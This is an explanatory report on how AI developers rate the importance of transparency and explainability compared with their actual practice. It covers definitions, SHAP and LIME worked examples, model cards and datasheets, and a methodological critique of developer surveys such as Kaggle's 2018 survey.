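# How AI Developers Rate Transparency and Explainability, and What They Do in Practice

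## What transparency and explainability mean in a developer's work

Governments, standards bodies and companies commonly ask for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be transparent and explainable. Transparency concerns what people can find out about a system, such as its purpose, data and test results. Explainability concerns whether a person can get an understandable account of why the system produced a particular output. Surveys regularly find that most AI developers call both important. A developer here is anyone who designs, trains, tests or integrates AI systems, though some studies prefer "practitioner" or "builder". It is harder to tell how far those ratings affect their daily work, partly because the two words cover several different tasks, from writing documentation to choosing one type of model over another.

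### Three terms and one loan model

Transparency means making information about an AI system available, including its data, purpose, limits, tests and workings. An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), defines it as meaning that "stakeholders receive relevant information about the system". By that definition, a document does not make a system more transparent if it never reaches the people who need it. Explainability is the ability to give a person an understandable account of why a system produced an output. Interpretability is how far a person can understand a model's internal workings directly, and the word also refers to research on those workings.

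Suppose a bank uses a short formula to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will default. The bank's analysts can read the formula line by line, but the bank tells outsiders nothing about it. The system is not transparent, even though the model is interpretable. A rejected applicant also gets no explanation, though the bank could easily write one.

Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with several hundred decision trees whose outputs add up to a score, and publishes the code, a description of the training data, and error rates by group. The system is now very transparent, but a reader still cannot tell by reading this material why one applicant scored 0.40. To explain the score, the bank can run a separate program that attributes each score to a few factors, and put "high existing debt" in the refusal letter. If the bank did this but kept the data and test results secret, the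 system would have explainability with very little transparency.

The common phrase "black box" covers two of these problems. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses it both for models too complicated for a human to understand and for proprietary models. A developer can fix the second problem by disclosing the model, but that doesn't make the model any less complicated.

Published definitions of transparency and explainability differ. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why", including what the output means to the user. Interpretability in this sense is close to what many developers would call an explanation. *Trustworthy AI* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2021) reserves explainability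 for understanding how a model decides and transparency for disclosure across the whole life of a software product. *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023), a Mozilla study, treats explainability as one part of transparency, alongside data provenance, environmental impact and clear responsibility.

The Australian Government's AI ethics principles, which Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues (2021) used to structure interviews in *AI Ethics Principles in Practice*, put transparency and explainability under one heading. That heading covers telling people when an AI system significantly affects them and explaining what the system is doing and why. A developer who rates such a combined item highly might have either task in mind.

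### Reading a model, or explaining it afterwards

The bank's short formula could be a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. With two features it looks like this, where p is the probability of default:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × income + c × debt

A developer can read the coefficients b and c directly. If c is 0.7 for each $10,000 of debt, each additional $10,000 multiplies the odds of default by about 2 (e^0.7), whatever the applicant earns. The developer can also spot a coefficient with an implausible sign, or a large one on a feature that should not matter, before the model goes into use. But Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that no user can be expected to follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, even if every weight is visible.

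Developers have nothing comparable to read in the several hundred trees, so they turn to a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes such an explanation as itself a model, a simpler and interpretable approximation of the original. The paper introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which treats the features as players in a cooperative game and the prediction as their joint payoff. It then uses a rule from game theory to divide the payoff among the features according to what each one adds.

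Suppose the complex model uses only income and debt. With neither feature known, the predicted default risk is 0.30. It is 0.20 with income only, 0.45 with debt only, and 0.40 with both. The two features together therefore moved the prediction up by 0.10, and the task is to share out that change. The difficulty is that each feature's effect depends on which one enters first, so the method averages over both orders:

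| Order | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first, then debt | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20 |
| Debt first, then income | 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05 | 0.45 − 0.30 = +0.15 |
| Average | −0.075 | +0.175 |

Income lowered this applicant's predicted risk by 0.075 and debt raised it by 0.175, which sum to the change of 0.10. For n features the general rule is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

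where φ(i) is the share of feature i, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are known. With two features both weights are one half, as in the table. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that give each feature one additive share, only this rule meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the prediction, starting from the base value. A missing feature must get zero. And if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, or the same, whatever the other inputs, its share must not fall.

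Using the rule takes some judgement. Twenty features make more than a million sets, so software usually approximates the shares. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so "income only" means averaging the prediction over plausible values of debt. A common shortcut treats the features as independent, although income and debt are not, and a different choice of reference data can change the shares for the same applicant. Li and colleagues note that rejected applicants ask both why the model turned them down and what they could do to qualify. The +0.175 helps answer the first question, but it does not mean that paying off the debt would cut the predicted risk by 0.175.

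Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a method for explaining a complex model's prediction for a single input. LIME makes many altered versions of the input and collects the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple model to those predictions, typically a linear one with only a few features, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. The simple model's weights are the explanation.

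Developers can use such output to find faults in their data. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The explanation of one prediction pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" happened to appear in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism class. A developer would see this as a fault in the data to fix, while a person affected by a model's decision may never hear of it.

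Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes in high-stakes settings is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should build interpretable models instead. The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate, and Lundberg and Lee observe that they often achieve the best results on large modern datasets. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* counters that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model that performs as well. This dispute also affects measurement, because a developer who takes Rudin's advice may never use SHAP or LIME, and a study that counts the use of explanation tools would record that developer as doing nothing.

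Explainability adds work that a team has to schedule, whichever approach it takes. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) covers explainability at every stage of a system's life, from inception through testing and monitoring to retirement. It has separate entries for developing, evaluating and deploying the component that produces explanations.

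### What the documents contain

Much of the work of transparency consists of producing documents, and three kinds come up repeatedly in research on developers.

A model card is a short document that states a model's intended use, data, test results and limitations. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that a card be one or two pages long and have nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

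Most of the work on a two-page model card comes before the writing. For the loan model, the team would have to decide which uses are out of scope, choose and justify a cut-off for refusal, and find test data that records the relevant groups. It would then have to compute error rates for each group and for combinations such as young women, with confidence intervals where possible, and repeat the analysis for each new release. When Mitchell and colleagues did this analysis for a model that detects smiles, they found that its "smiling" predictions were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, a larger gap than its other results would suggest. They also conceded that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice" and that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it.

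A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. The questions in a datasheet fall into seven groups: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. One question is whether the data is a representative sample of a larger set. This is hard for a bank to answer, because it knows who defaulted only among the people it lent to. Other questions cover who collected the data and what they were paid, whether the people in it consented, and whether the team kept the raw version.

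Developers can answer many of these questions only if they keep records as they go, so Gebru and colleagues advise reading them all before collecting any data and answering each group at the relevant stage. They oppose automating the process because they want dataset creators to reflect on their choices while there is still time to change them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends datasheets, advising organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registries without one.

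A system card is a longer report that a laboratory publishes on the testing and risks of a released AI system. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) credits Meta with formalising the argument for system cards, that risk arises in the whole chain from data to model to product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates this argument well, because the two products share the same model weights but have different safeguards. The document is about 210 pages long, of which less than one page describes the training data. It reports tests covering catastrophic risks, cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (roughly, whether the model behaves as its developers intend), model welfare and general capabilities.

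Such a report takes far more engineering work than a model card. Anthropic tested several versions of the model, monitored its use inside the company, analysed its internal workings and brought in external testers. Developers also revise these reports after release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 carries corrections dated two days after publication, some of them to mislabelled figures. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and had expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests by September 9. None of this lets a user know why the system gave a particular answer, because a report written at release cannot explain an output that the system produces later.

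### Ratings, reports and observations

Evidence about developers comes at three levels. Stated importance is how important survey respondents say something is. Reported practice is what respondents say they or their organisations do. Observed practice is what researchers can check without asking developers, such as published documentation or behaviour in an experiment. A developer at the bank might truthfully rate transparency "very important" and report that the team documents its models, even though an outsider searching for a model card finds none.

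Developers can rate transparency as important without giving up accuracy or missing a deadline, but putting it into practice may require either. The answers a survey offers can also make a high rating easier to give. Developers give ratings as individuals but work inside organisations. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky gathered answers from 59 builders with experience in transparency, and found a noticeable discrepancy between the information these builders provided and the information they would recommend providing. They also found that leadership rarely made transparency a priority. The study is small, and only 19 of its 52 survey respondents finished the questionnaire, but the respondents were specialists, from whom one would expect unusually good practice. Developers can also do more than their ratings suggest, when a regulator or a customer requires documents from a team that sees little point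 in them.

Reported practice can differ from observed practice because the two capture different things. Sanderson and colleagues interviewed 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and transparency and explainability came up in 18 of the interviews. That is good evidence of what these people discuss, but weaker evidence of what their systems disclose, especially as each had received a summary of the principles beforehand. Respondents may forget, describe their best project, or count an internal wiki page that no auditor will see. Observation has limits too. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyses about 32,000 model cards, a far larger sample than in any interview study, but a published card may be a template with little in it, and such a count misses careful internal records.

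Stated importance is also hard to compare directly with observed practice because surveys count people, while audits count models or companies. A developer who wants to publish a model card may need permission from lawyers, and many of the models on a public sharing site may come from people no survey reached. Surveys and audits may also measure different qualities. If a survey covers explainability and an audit covers whether companies disclose their training data, the results can differ widely even if every developer does exactly what they consider important.

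## Surveys that ask developers how important transparency is

Surveys are less common than interviews in research on responsible AI in industry. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies, of which 28 used surveys and 106 used interviews.

The surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, about 85% of respondents said it was "always" or "frequently" important that a model be understandable. In another, transparency ranked first among 21 principles, and in a third it ranked sixth among eight. The results differ partly because different people answered. The researchers also asked different questions, offered different answer choices and meant different things by transparency, and any of these differences can change a result substantially.

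### Asking how often, and asking how much

In 2018 the data science website KDnuggets asked its readers about the models they had built that year: "how often was it important that the model be humanly understandable/explainable?" Of the more than 500 votes reported in KDnuggets' *How Important is that Machine Learning Model be Understandable?*, 37% were for "always", 48% for "frequently" and 2% for "never", which leaves about 13% for "rarely", the only other option.

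Answers on a frequency scale like this describe the voters' projects at least as much as their values. Someone who builds credit models might answer "always" because the bank insists on explanations, even if they find them a nuisance, while someone who cares a great deal about explanations might answer "rarely" after a year spent on film recommendations. The scale also has no "sometimes". A voter who needed an understandable model in four projects out of ten had to choose between "frequently" and "rarely", and the headline figure of 85% depends on which answer such voters chose.

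About 69% of the voters worked for a company or for themselves, and they were the group most likely to choose "frequently" (51.6%). Academic researchers were the most likely to choose "always". Students were the least concerned, though 76% picked one of the top two answers. KDnuggets was surprised to find more concern in the United States and Canada (88.5%) than in Europe (81.9%), since the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had taken effect that May. But the two regions cast roughly 180 and 170 votes, so a gap of that size could be due to chance even in a random sample.

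The voters were also not a random sample, since they were readers of a data science website who chose to answer a poll about understandable models. The poll is good early evidence that many people who built models repeatedly needed to explain them, but we can't use it to estimate the share of all developers who did.

An importance scale asks about strength instead of frequency. Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025), in *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, surveyed 414 people from 43 countries in roles such as developer, manager, tester and security expert. They found 276 of them through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and 138 through forums and networks such as Reddit, LinkedIn and Kaggle. Not all of them built AI: 107 had no experience of developing it. The researchers put the question about the importance of transparency and explainability only to developers,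 architects and data scientists with AI experience, a group of 142. They answered as follows:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely important | 52.5% |
| Moderately important | 23.7% |
| Somewhat important | 15.1% |
| Not very important | 5.1% |
| Not at all important | 3.6% |

Baldwin and colleagues report that 76.2% of developers consider transparency and explainability at least "moderately important". The figure rises to 91.3% if "somewhat important" is included and falls to 52.5% if only the top answer is counted. All three figures are correct, but "moderately important" is a weak endorsement in ordinary English, and a reader who sees only "76% of developers call transparency important" will probably imagine something stronger.

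Three of the five answers mean the principle has some importance and only two mean it doesn't, so a respondent with no particular view who picks the middle one chooses "somewhat important". The list also has no "very important" between "extremely" and "moderately". Developers who would have said "very" had to choose one of those two, and the 52.5% probably includes many who chose "extremely".

The question also combined transparency with explainability, as the Australian principles do, so it is again unclear what a high rating refers to. The definition of the principle that Baldwin and colleagues adopted covers explainability, open-source data and algorithms, the right to information, notice that an AI system is making a decision, and regular reporting.

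Developers who knew more about AI ethics principles also tended to rate transparency and explainability as more important, and the association remained significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests. Learning about the principles may persuade people that they are important, or people who already care may go and read about them. Some people may also give high answers on every scale. One survey at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

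### Setting transparency beside other principles

Respondents can rate every principle as extremely important, so a rating of transparency alone is weak evidence of their priorities. Several studies have therefore compared transparency with other principles, though in quite different ways.

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) asked people to pick five values from a list of 12, then rate some of them, and finally choose between pairs in conflict. *AI Ethics* (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2022) used a five-point scale for each of a long list of principles and ranked them by how many respondents agreed with them. *Ethics in the Age of AI* (Pant, Hoda and colleagues, 2023) asked practitioners which principles they were aware of and how hard each was to follow. Baldwin and colleagues asked every respondent with AI development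 experience which of nine principles they considered in their work.

| Study | Who answered | What they answered | Transparency | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | 175 US practitioners, compared with 743 members of the public and 755 crowdworkers | Five picks from 12 values, importance ratings, trade-offs | Practitioners rated it lower than the public did | Practitioners rated it lower than the public did |
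| Khan and colleagues | 99 practitioners and lawmakers in 20 countries | Agreement with each principle | First, with explainability listed separately and last | Third overall |
| Pant and colleagues | 100 practitioners | Principles they were aware of | Sixth of eight, combined with explainability | First |
| Baldwin and colleagues | 307 people with AI development experience | Principles they considered in development | Second of nine, combined with explainability | First |

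Privacy ranks high in most of these results, but not always first. In the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, requirements analysts (who write down what a system has to do) in North America and Europe named privacy most often as a priority, followed by transparency and explainability. Among analysts from the rest of the world, privacy came third and transparency fifth. The percentages imply that these groups had only 15, nine and eight people, so two or three different answers could have changed the order.

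#### Picking from a list

Asking respondents to pick a fixed number of values from a list stops them from calling everything important, but the resulting percentages can't be compared with ratings. If everyone picks five values out of 12, each value is chosen by an average of 42% of respondents, however much they care about all of them. If everyone picks only two, the average falls to 17%. If a fifth of developers choose transparency, it is therefore slightly above average on a list where they pick two values, but well below average on one where they pick five.

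In the study by Jakesch and colleagues, 76% of the public put safety among their five choices, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners spread their choices more widely. They picked fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. The format doesn't show whether a practitioner who left out transparency would have ranked it sixth or didn't care about it at all.

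#### Rating a described system

Jakesch and colleagues then gave respondents a concrete system to think about. One was a bank's model that automatically rejects thousands of loan applications, and others diagnosed patients, matched advertisements to web users or recommended films. They defined each value and asked a question such as "How important is it that the system is transparent?", with five possible answers up to "extremely important". Their definition of transparency begins with "A transparent AI system produces decisions that people can understand." It also includes insight into why and how a system decided, which is much closer to explainability than to publishing documents.

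The public rated transparency in this sense higher than practitioners did. Jakesch and colleagues fitted a statistical model that took account of the scenario and of respondents' age, gender, ethnicity, education and politics, among other things. In this model, practitioners' ratings were 0.09 lower. The model's baselines imply a scale from 0 to 1 with neighbouring answers 0.25 apart, so the typical difference was about a third of one step. This gap was small, but only accountability had a larger one (0.10). There was no measurable gap for autonomy.

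The importance of transparency depended more on the system than on who was asked. It was 0.16 lower for the film service than for the bank, nearly twice the drop from the public to practitioners. Survey questions about "AI systems" in general leave each respondent to imagine an application. A developer who has medical diagnosis in mind will probably answer differently from one who thinks of films, even if the two would agree about any particular system.

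Practitioners' lower ratings partly reflect the makeup of the two samples. Women and black respondents tended to rate the values higher, and both groups made up a smaller share of the practitioners than of the public sample. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that this explains about 15% of the overall difference in ratings. Familiarity with machine learning did not predict lower ratings, so technical knowledge itself does not seem to be the reason. They caution that they relied on practitioners' own account of their expertise and did not examine whether the groups understood the values differently. A practitioner may read "transparent" and think of how hard it would be to deliver, while a member of the public thinks only of the benefit.

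#### Choosing between two values

The study's remaining task presented trade-offs. Respondents read, for example, that reducing potential harms might require developers to keep a system's decision process opaque, and then answered the question "Should they prioritize safety or transparency?" Some saw a reversed version, in which revealing the process created additional risks, so that word order would not favour either side. Respondents could express a strong or weak preference, or remain undecided.

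Most respondents in all three groups chose safety over transparency. Practitioners did not differ measurably from the public on this question, although they had rated transparency lower when it stood alone. Respondents who chose safety may still think transparency is important, since someone can rate two things highly and prefer one of them. A high rating is therefore weak evidence of what a person would give up. The conflict was also hypothetical, and Jakesch and colleagues chose the pairs from conflicts discussed in earlier literature. They did not ask about trade-offs that developers may face more often, such as transparency against meeting a deadline or keeping a model secret from competitors.

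#### Agreeing with a list

Transparency got its best result in the survey by Khan and colleagues. They report that 77.8% of respondents thought it the most significant principle, followed by accountability (71.7%) and privacy (69.7%). These are the shares of respondents who agreed that each principle mattered, not the shares who chose it as their favourite. Respondents could agree with as many principles as they liked, which is why the figures add up to more than 200%.

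As a result, the ranking has many ties. Among practitioners, the 21 principles share only eight ranks. Privacy is tied with three other principles at rank four, but six principles rank above it. Asking people to order the principles themselves would have forced them to break such ties, though few people could order 21 abstract principles carefully.

Practitioners and lawmakers both ranked transparency first and explainability, a separate item, last. Yet Khan and colleagues describe transparency as providing explanations of models and decision-making structures that stakeholders can understand, which overlaps heavily with explainability.

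This result has at least two possible explanations. Respondents may have taken transparency in its everyday sense of openness and explainability as a narrower technical property, and may really care more about openness. Or they may have agreed with the more familiar word, which appears in nearly every set of AI principles. The answers don't show which is right. But the result is a reason for caution about surveys that use a single item called "transparency and explainability", as Pant and colleagues and Baldwin and colleagues do. Respondents could rate the combined item highly because of the word "transparency", even if they care much less about explainability.

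Khan and colleagues recruited respondents through industry contacts, law forums, social networks and personal email between September 2021 and April 2022. The journal version of *AI Ethics* (Khan, Akbar and colleagues, 2023) describes the respondents as "randomly selected", which is hard to reconcile with this recruitment. In the 2022 version, the ranking gives group sizes of 29 lawmakers and 52 practitioners, 18 fewer in total than the 99 people surveyed, so even the ranks are approximate. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have understood the items differently and that the findings do not generalise on a large scale.

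#### Being aware of a principle

Transparency ranked lower in the survey by Pant and colleagues, but they asked a different question: which of the Australian Government's eight AI ethics principles practitioners were aware of. Sanderson and colleagues gave their interviewees the same list. Privacy protection and security received 18.03% of the answers, and transparency and explainability received 11.83%.

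The percentages are shares of all the boxes people ticked, and they fit a total of 355 ticks exactly. The 12% for transparency and explainability therefore means that 42 of the 100 respondents had heard of it, compared with 64 for privacy. Another 12 ticked "all", which could raise the transparency figure to as many as 54. Counting respondents instead of ticks keeps the principles in the same order, but it puts awareness of transparency at about half rather than 12%.

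Awareness is also a poor measure of importance. When Pant and colleagues asked respondents how they had learned about AI ethics, the most common answer was workplace rules and policies. Many companies have had privacy rules for years, so a practitioner may have had privacy training without thinking privacy matters most. The respondents were also fairly new to the work. About 71% had two years' experience or less, and 83 of the 100 came from Prolific, where the researchers filtered for people employed in information technology.

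The same survey, by Pant and colleagues, asked how challenging each principle was to follow, and offered "no experience" alongside the answers from "very" to "not at all" challenging. For transparency and explainability, 24% chose "very", close to the highest share, 27% for human-centred values. Without the "no experience" option, a practitioner who had never tried to explain a model's output would have had to guess or skip the question. Importance scales usually have no such option. Baldwin and colleagues offered "prefer not to say" on some questions, though that is different from having no opinion, and their published results for the importance of transparency show only the five grades.

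### Why high ratings are easy to give

*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026), a small study at Geneva University Hospitals, shows what can happen when people rate something they hardly know. The researchers ran six workshops on what transparency people need from medical AI. The 31 panel members were mostly potential users and people such systems would affect, including health professionals, patients and medical students. Only four were software developers.

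All 29 people who answered the opening questionnaire had used AI privately, and 24 had used it at work. Thirteen had never encountered the concept of AI transparency, but 25 of the 29 rated it important or very important. Only 16 people knew the concept, so at least nine of those 25 ratings came from people who had never encountered it.

"Transparency" is an ordinary word with pleasant associations, and a patient can reasonably want openness from a hospital without having heard of model cards. But such a rating expresses general approval of an idea, and a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about what to build or disclose.

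Developers know more about AI than this panel did, but survey respondents may not all be experts. In the survey by Pant and colleagues, 13% were not very familiar, or not familiar at all, with the concept of AI ethics. Baldwin and colleagues found that 89.3% of those with AI development experience were at least somewhat familiar with transparency and explainability, compared with less than 70% of those without it.

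In a study by Bjelogrlic and colleagues, a short briefing on explanation methods and their limits did not substantially change how much transparency participants required of AI. The researchers first described five uses of AI, from a chatbot for patients to a system that recommends treatment, and asked participants for the minimum transparency, from 1 to 10, that they would need to accept each use. At the next workshop, they gave a briefing of at most 20 minutes on black boxes, post hoc explanations, models that are interpretable by design and the limits of each method, then asked the same questions again.

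This evidence is limited. The second set of answers concerned minimum requirements, so it does not show that the original importance ratings would have stayed the same. Four participants joined only at the workshop with the briefing, and no comparison group answered twice without a briefing. Bjelogrlic and colleagues stress that a single, self-selected panel can't yield population estimates. Still, participants demanded more transparency as the perceived risk of the use increased, so they were not answering at random. Their requirements depended on what the system would do to a patient, and the briefing seems to have had little further effect.

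#### Ceiling effects

When most people choose the top of a scale, it no longer separates those who care a lot from those who care a little. Survey researchers call this a ceiling effect. For example, two developers at a bank might both rate transparency "extremely important", even though one would delay a launch by a month to give rejected applicants proper reasons and the other would not delay it by a day.

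More than half of the developers in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues chose the highest answer, which makes it harder to compare principles. Several can score near the top, and small differences in wording then determine their order. High ratings also hide change. If a company asks its staff to rate the importance of explainability before and after training them in it, those who began at "extremely important" cannot give a higher rating, even if the training doubled the time they were willing to spend on explanations.

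A longer scale helps only a little if everyone still chooses the highest ratings. Questions that impose a trade-off or a limit work better, as the choices between safety and transparency show. The Geneva workshops instead removed a constraint. Participants sorted possible transparency measures into "essential", "useful but not essential" and "accessory", and one rule was "the impossible does not exist", meaning that they should ignore whether a measure was feasible. This made sense because the researchers wanted to learn what people needed before discussing solutions. Most surveys that ask about importance also leave out such constraints, but without telling respondents.

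#### Social desirability

People also tend to give answers that make them look good, to the researcher or to themselves. Questions about ethics are prone to this social desirability bias. Few developers would want to tell a university researcher that they don't mind if nobody understands their system's decisions. The survey's definition of transparency can add to the pressure. It is hard to rate transparency as unimportant when it is defined, as Jakesch and colleagues defined it, as decisions that people can understand and developers who do their best to provide insight.

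As a precaution, Baldwin and colleagues told potential participants that the survey was about AI practices, without using the word "ethics", and asked general questions about AI before turning to principles. They also collected no identifying information. Some respondents were frank. Asked about the ethics statements in their research papers, one AI researcher wrote, "Honestly I lie and alway repeat the same 2 sentences". One answer can't show how common this is, but it does show that a person can supply the approved words when asked without attaching any importance to them.

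Social desirability probably raises ratings of transparency more often than it lowers them, so the overall level of the ratings deserves the most suspicion. But it can't explain everything in these surveys. If respondents were only giving the approved answer, they probably wouldn't care so much less about transparency in a film service than in a bank, or put explainability at the bottom of a list. Practitioners, who should know the approved answer best, probably wouldn't have rated transparency lower than the public did. These differences contain real information about where people think transparency matters more or less.

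#### Self-selection

Every sample described here consists of developers who chose to take part, and nobody has a complete list of AI developers from which to draw a random sample. People who care about a subject are more likely to start a survey about it and to finish it. Baldwin and colleagues received 356 responses through online forums, of which 154 were incomplete. Of the 450 people they recruited on Prolific, 120 did not finish. We don't know how the people who didn't finish would have rated transparency, but probably not all of them were as interested in it as those who did.

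Paying participants helps with this problem by bringing in people who have no special interest in the topic, but some will rush, exaggerate their experience or let a chatbot write their answers. Baldwin and colleagues removed 24 participants whose written answers looked AI-generated, and acknowledged that they may have missed some and wrongly excluded others. Jakesch and colleagues dropped anyone who failed more than one comprehension check on the scenarios, which reduced their practitioner sample from 175 to 140.

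The make-up of a sample can affect the ratings even when everybody answers honestly. Baldwin and colleagues cite Olson and colleagues (2025), who found that people from marginalised groups reported ethical concerns more often. That fits the higher ratings from women and black respondents in the study by Jakesch and colleagues. Two surveys with identical questions could therefore produce different ratings just because one reached more women. Women made up 31% of respondents in the survey by Baldwin and colleagues, 29% in the one by Pant and colleagues, and 40% of the practitioners in the study by Jakesch and colleagues.

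Self-selection weakens some findings more than others. Jakesch and colleagues recruited most of their practitioners through an open call on Twitter, which probably attracted people more interested in responsible AI than the average developer. These volunteers still rated transparency lower than a sample that matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and income. If interest in the subject raised the practitioners' ratings, the true gap between developers and the public is wider than the measured one.

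## Surveys that ask about both importance and practice

When separate studies measure importance and practice, their results can differ simply because different people took part. Asking the same people about both avoids this problem, although those who volunteer may still care more about transparency than other developers do. Three surveys have done this, but they count very different things as practice: exploring what a model has learned, choosing an algorithm that is easy to explain, and finding transparency features in the AI tools one uses.

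### Kaggle's 2018 survey

Kaggle is a website where data scientists share datasets and enter machine learning competitions. For one week in October 2018, Kaggle (2018) ran a survey that it advertised mainly on its own email list, forums and social media. The survey received 23,859 usable responses from 147 countries. Not all respondents were developers. About a quarter were students or out of work, and about 40% built machine learning models as part of their work. The survey predates ChatGPT, and respondents worked most often with numerical data.

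The survey asked "How do you perceive the importance of the following topics?" and listed three: fairness and bias, reproducibility, and being able to explain a model's outputs or predictions. One of the possible answers was "No opinion; I do not know". Several questions about practice came next. One published analysis of the raw data reported these results:

| Question | People who answered | Result |
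|---|---|---|
| Importance of being able to explain outputs | About 14,900 | Almost 90% considered it important |
| Share of data projects that involve exploring model insights | About 13,300 | 12% said none, and 60% said under half |
| Preferred methods for explaining a model's decisions | About 13,400 | Plotting predicted against actual results was the most common |
| Whether models are "black boxes" | About 13,400 | 10% were confident of explaining most or all models |

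The figure of almost 90% also applied to fairness and reproducibility, so it doesn't show which of the three topics people would rank first or how strongly they felt about any of them.

#### How many people said one thing and did another

The obvious comparison is between the 90% who called explaining outputs important and the 60% who explored model insights in under half of their projects. The analysis did not report how many people were in both groups, but simple arithmetic sets a minimum. If both percentages described the same people, only 10% did not call explaining important. Even if all of them were among the 60%, that would leave 50% who did call it important and still explored insights in under half of their projects:

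minimum overlap = 90% + 60% − 100% = 50%

The overlap could not be larger than 60%, the size of the smaller group, so it would have to lie between 50% and 60%.

But the two percentages are based on different sets of respondents. In Kaggle's survey, anyone who answered "no opinion" about explaining outputs skipped all the questions about exploring and explaining models, so the people most likely to have no practice to report were not asked about it. Others left the survey partway through. About 14,900 people answered the importance question, and about 13,300 answered the one about projects.

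We can redo the calculation with people instead of percentages. Sixty percent of 13,300 is about 8,000 people who explored model insights in under half of their projects. Ten percent of 14,900 is about 1,500 people who did not call explaining important. In the worst case, all 1,500 were among the 8,000. That would still leave about 6,500 people who called explaining important but explored model insights in under half of their projects, or 49% of those who answered the question about projects. The true figure is probably higher, because anyone in the 1,500 who had no opinion can't have been among the 8,000. If half of them had no opinion, the minimum rises to about 54%.

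The different bases hardly change the result for people who answered both questions. They matter more for claims about data scientists in general, because about 9,000 of the 23,859 respondents didn't answer the question about the importance of explaining outputs, and their views and practices are unknown.

#### What the practice questions measured

The question was "Approximately what percent of your data projects involve exploring model insights?", and many data projects have no model. The answers therefore don't show that 6,500 people failed to do what they considered important. Suppose a bank analyst completes ten projects in a year, seven that consist of cleaning data and preparing sales reports and three that involve training a model. If the analyst examines all three models thoroughly, the correct answer is 30%, which puts the analyst among the 60%.

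In KDnuggets' poll of the same year, 85% of voters chose "always" or "frequently", which shows how much this can matter. The voters were probably similar to Kaggle's respondents, but they were thinking only of models they had built. Those who built simple models may also have had no need to explore them separately.

Other features of the questions probably make practice look more common than it was. Kaggle also asked "In what circumstances would you explore model insights and interpret your model's predictions?" Balint (2023), in *Final Project Initial Research*, reproduces the six possible answers, of which respondents could tick as many as they liked:

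- "Only for very important models that are already in production"
- "For all models right before putting the model in production"
- "When determining whether it is worth it to put the model into production"
- "When building a model that was specifically designed to produce such insights"
- "When first exploring a new ML model or dataset"
- "I do not explore and interpret model insights and predictions"

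The question is about what people would do, and five of the six answers describe some kind of exploration. None mentions explaining anything to users, customers or people the model affects. A developer at the bank who checks every model before launch could tick the second answer even if the bank never gives rejected applicants a reason.

The question about methods has a similar problem. It listed 13 methods, including SHAP and LIME, and the most popular was plotting predicted against actual results. For the loan model, such a plot would show whether about 40% of applicants with a predicted risk of 0.40 defaulted. This is a useful test of accuracy, but it doesn't show why one applicant scored 0.40. Someone who used no other method would still count as explaining their models. The second most popular method was examining feature importances, which does address what a model relies on.

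Only 10% of respondents were confident that they could explain most or all models, and another 48% said they could explain many. About 35% considered models to be black boxes, though most of this group thought that experts could explain them. People who explored insights in a larger share of their projects were not noticeably more confident, perhaps because practice also teaches people how much they can't explain.

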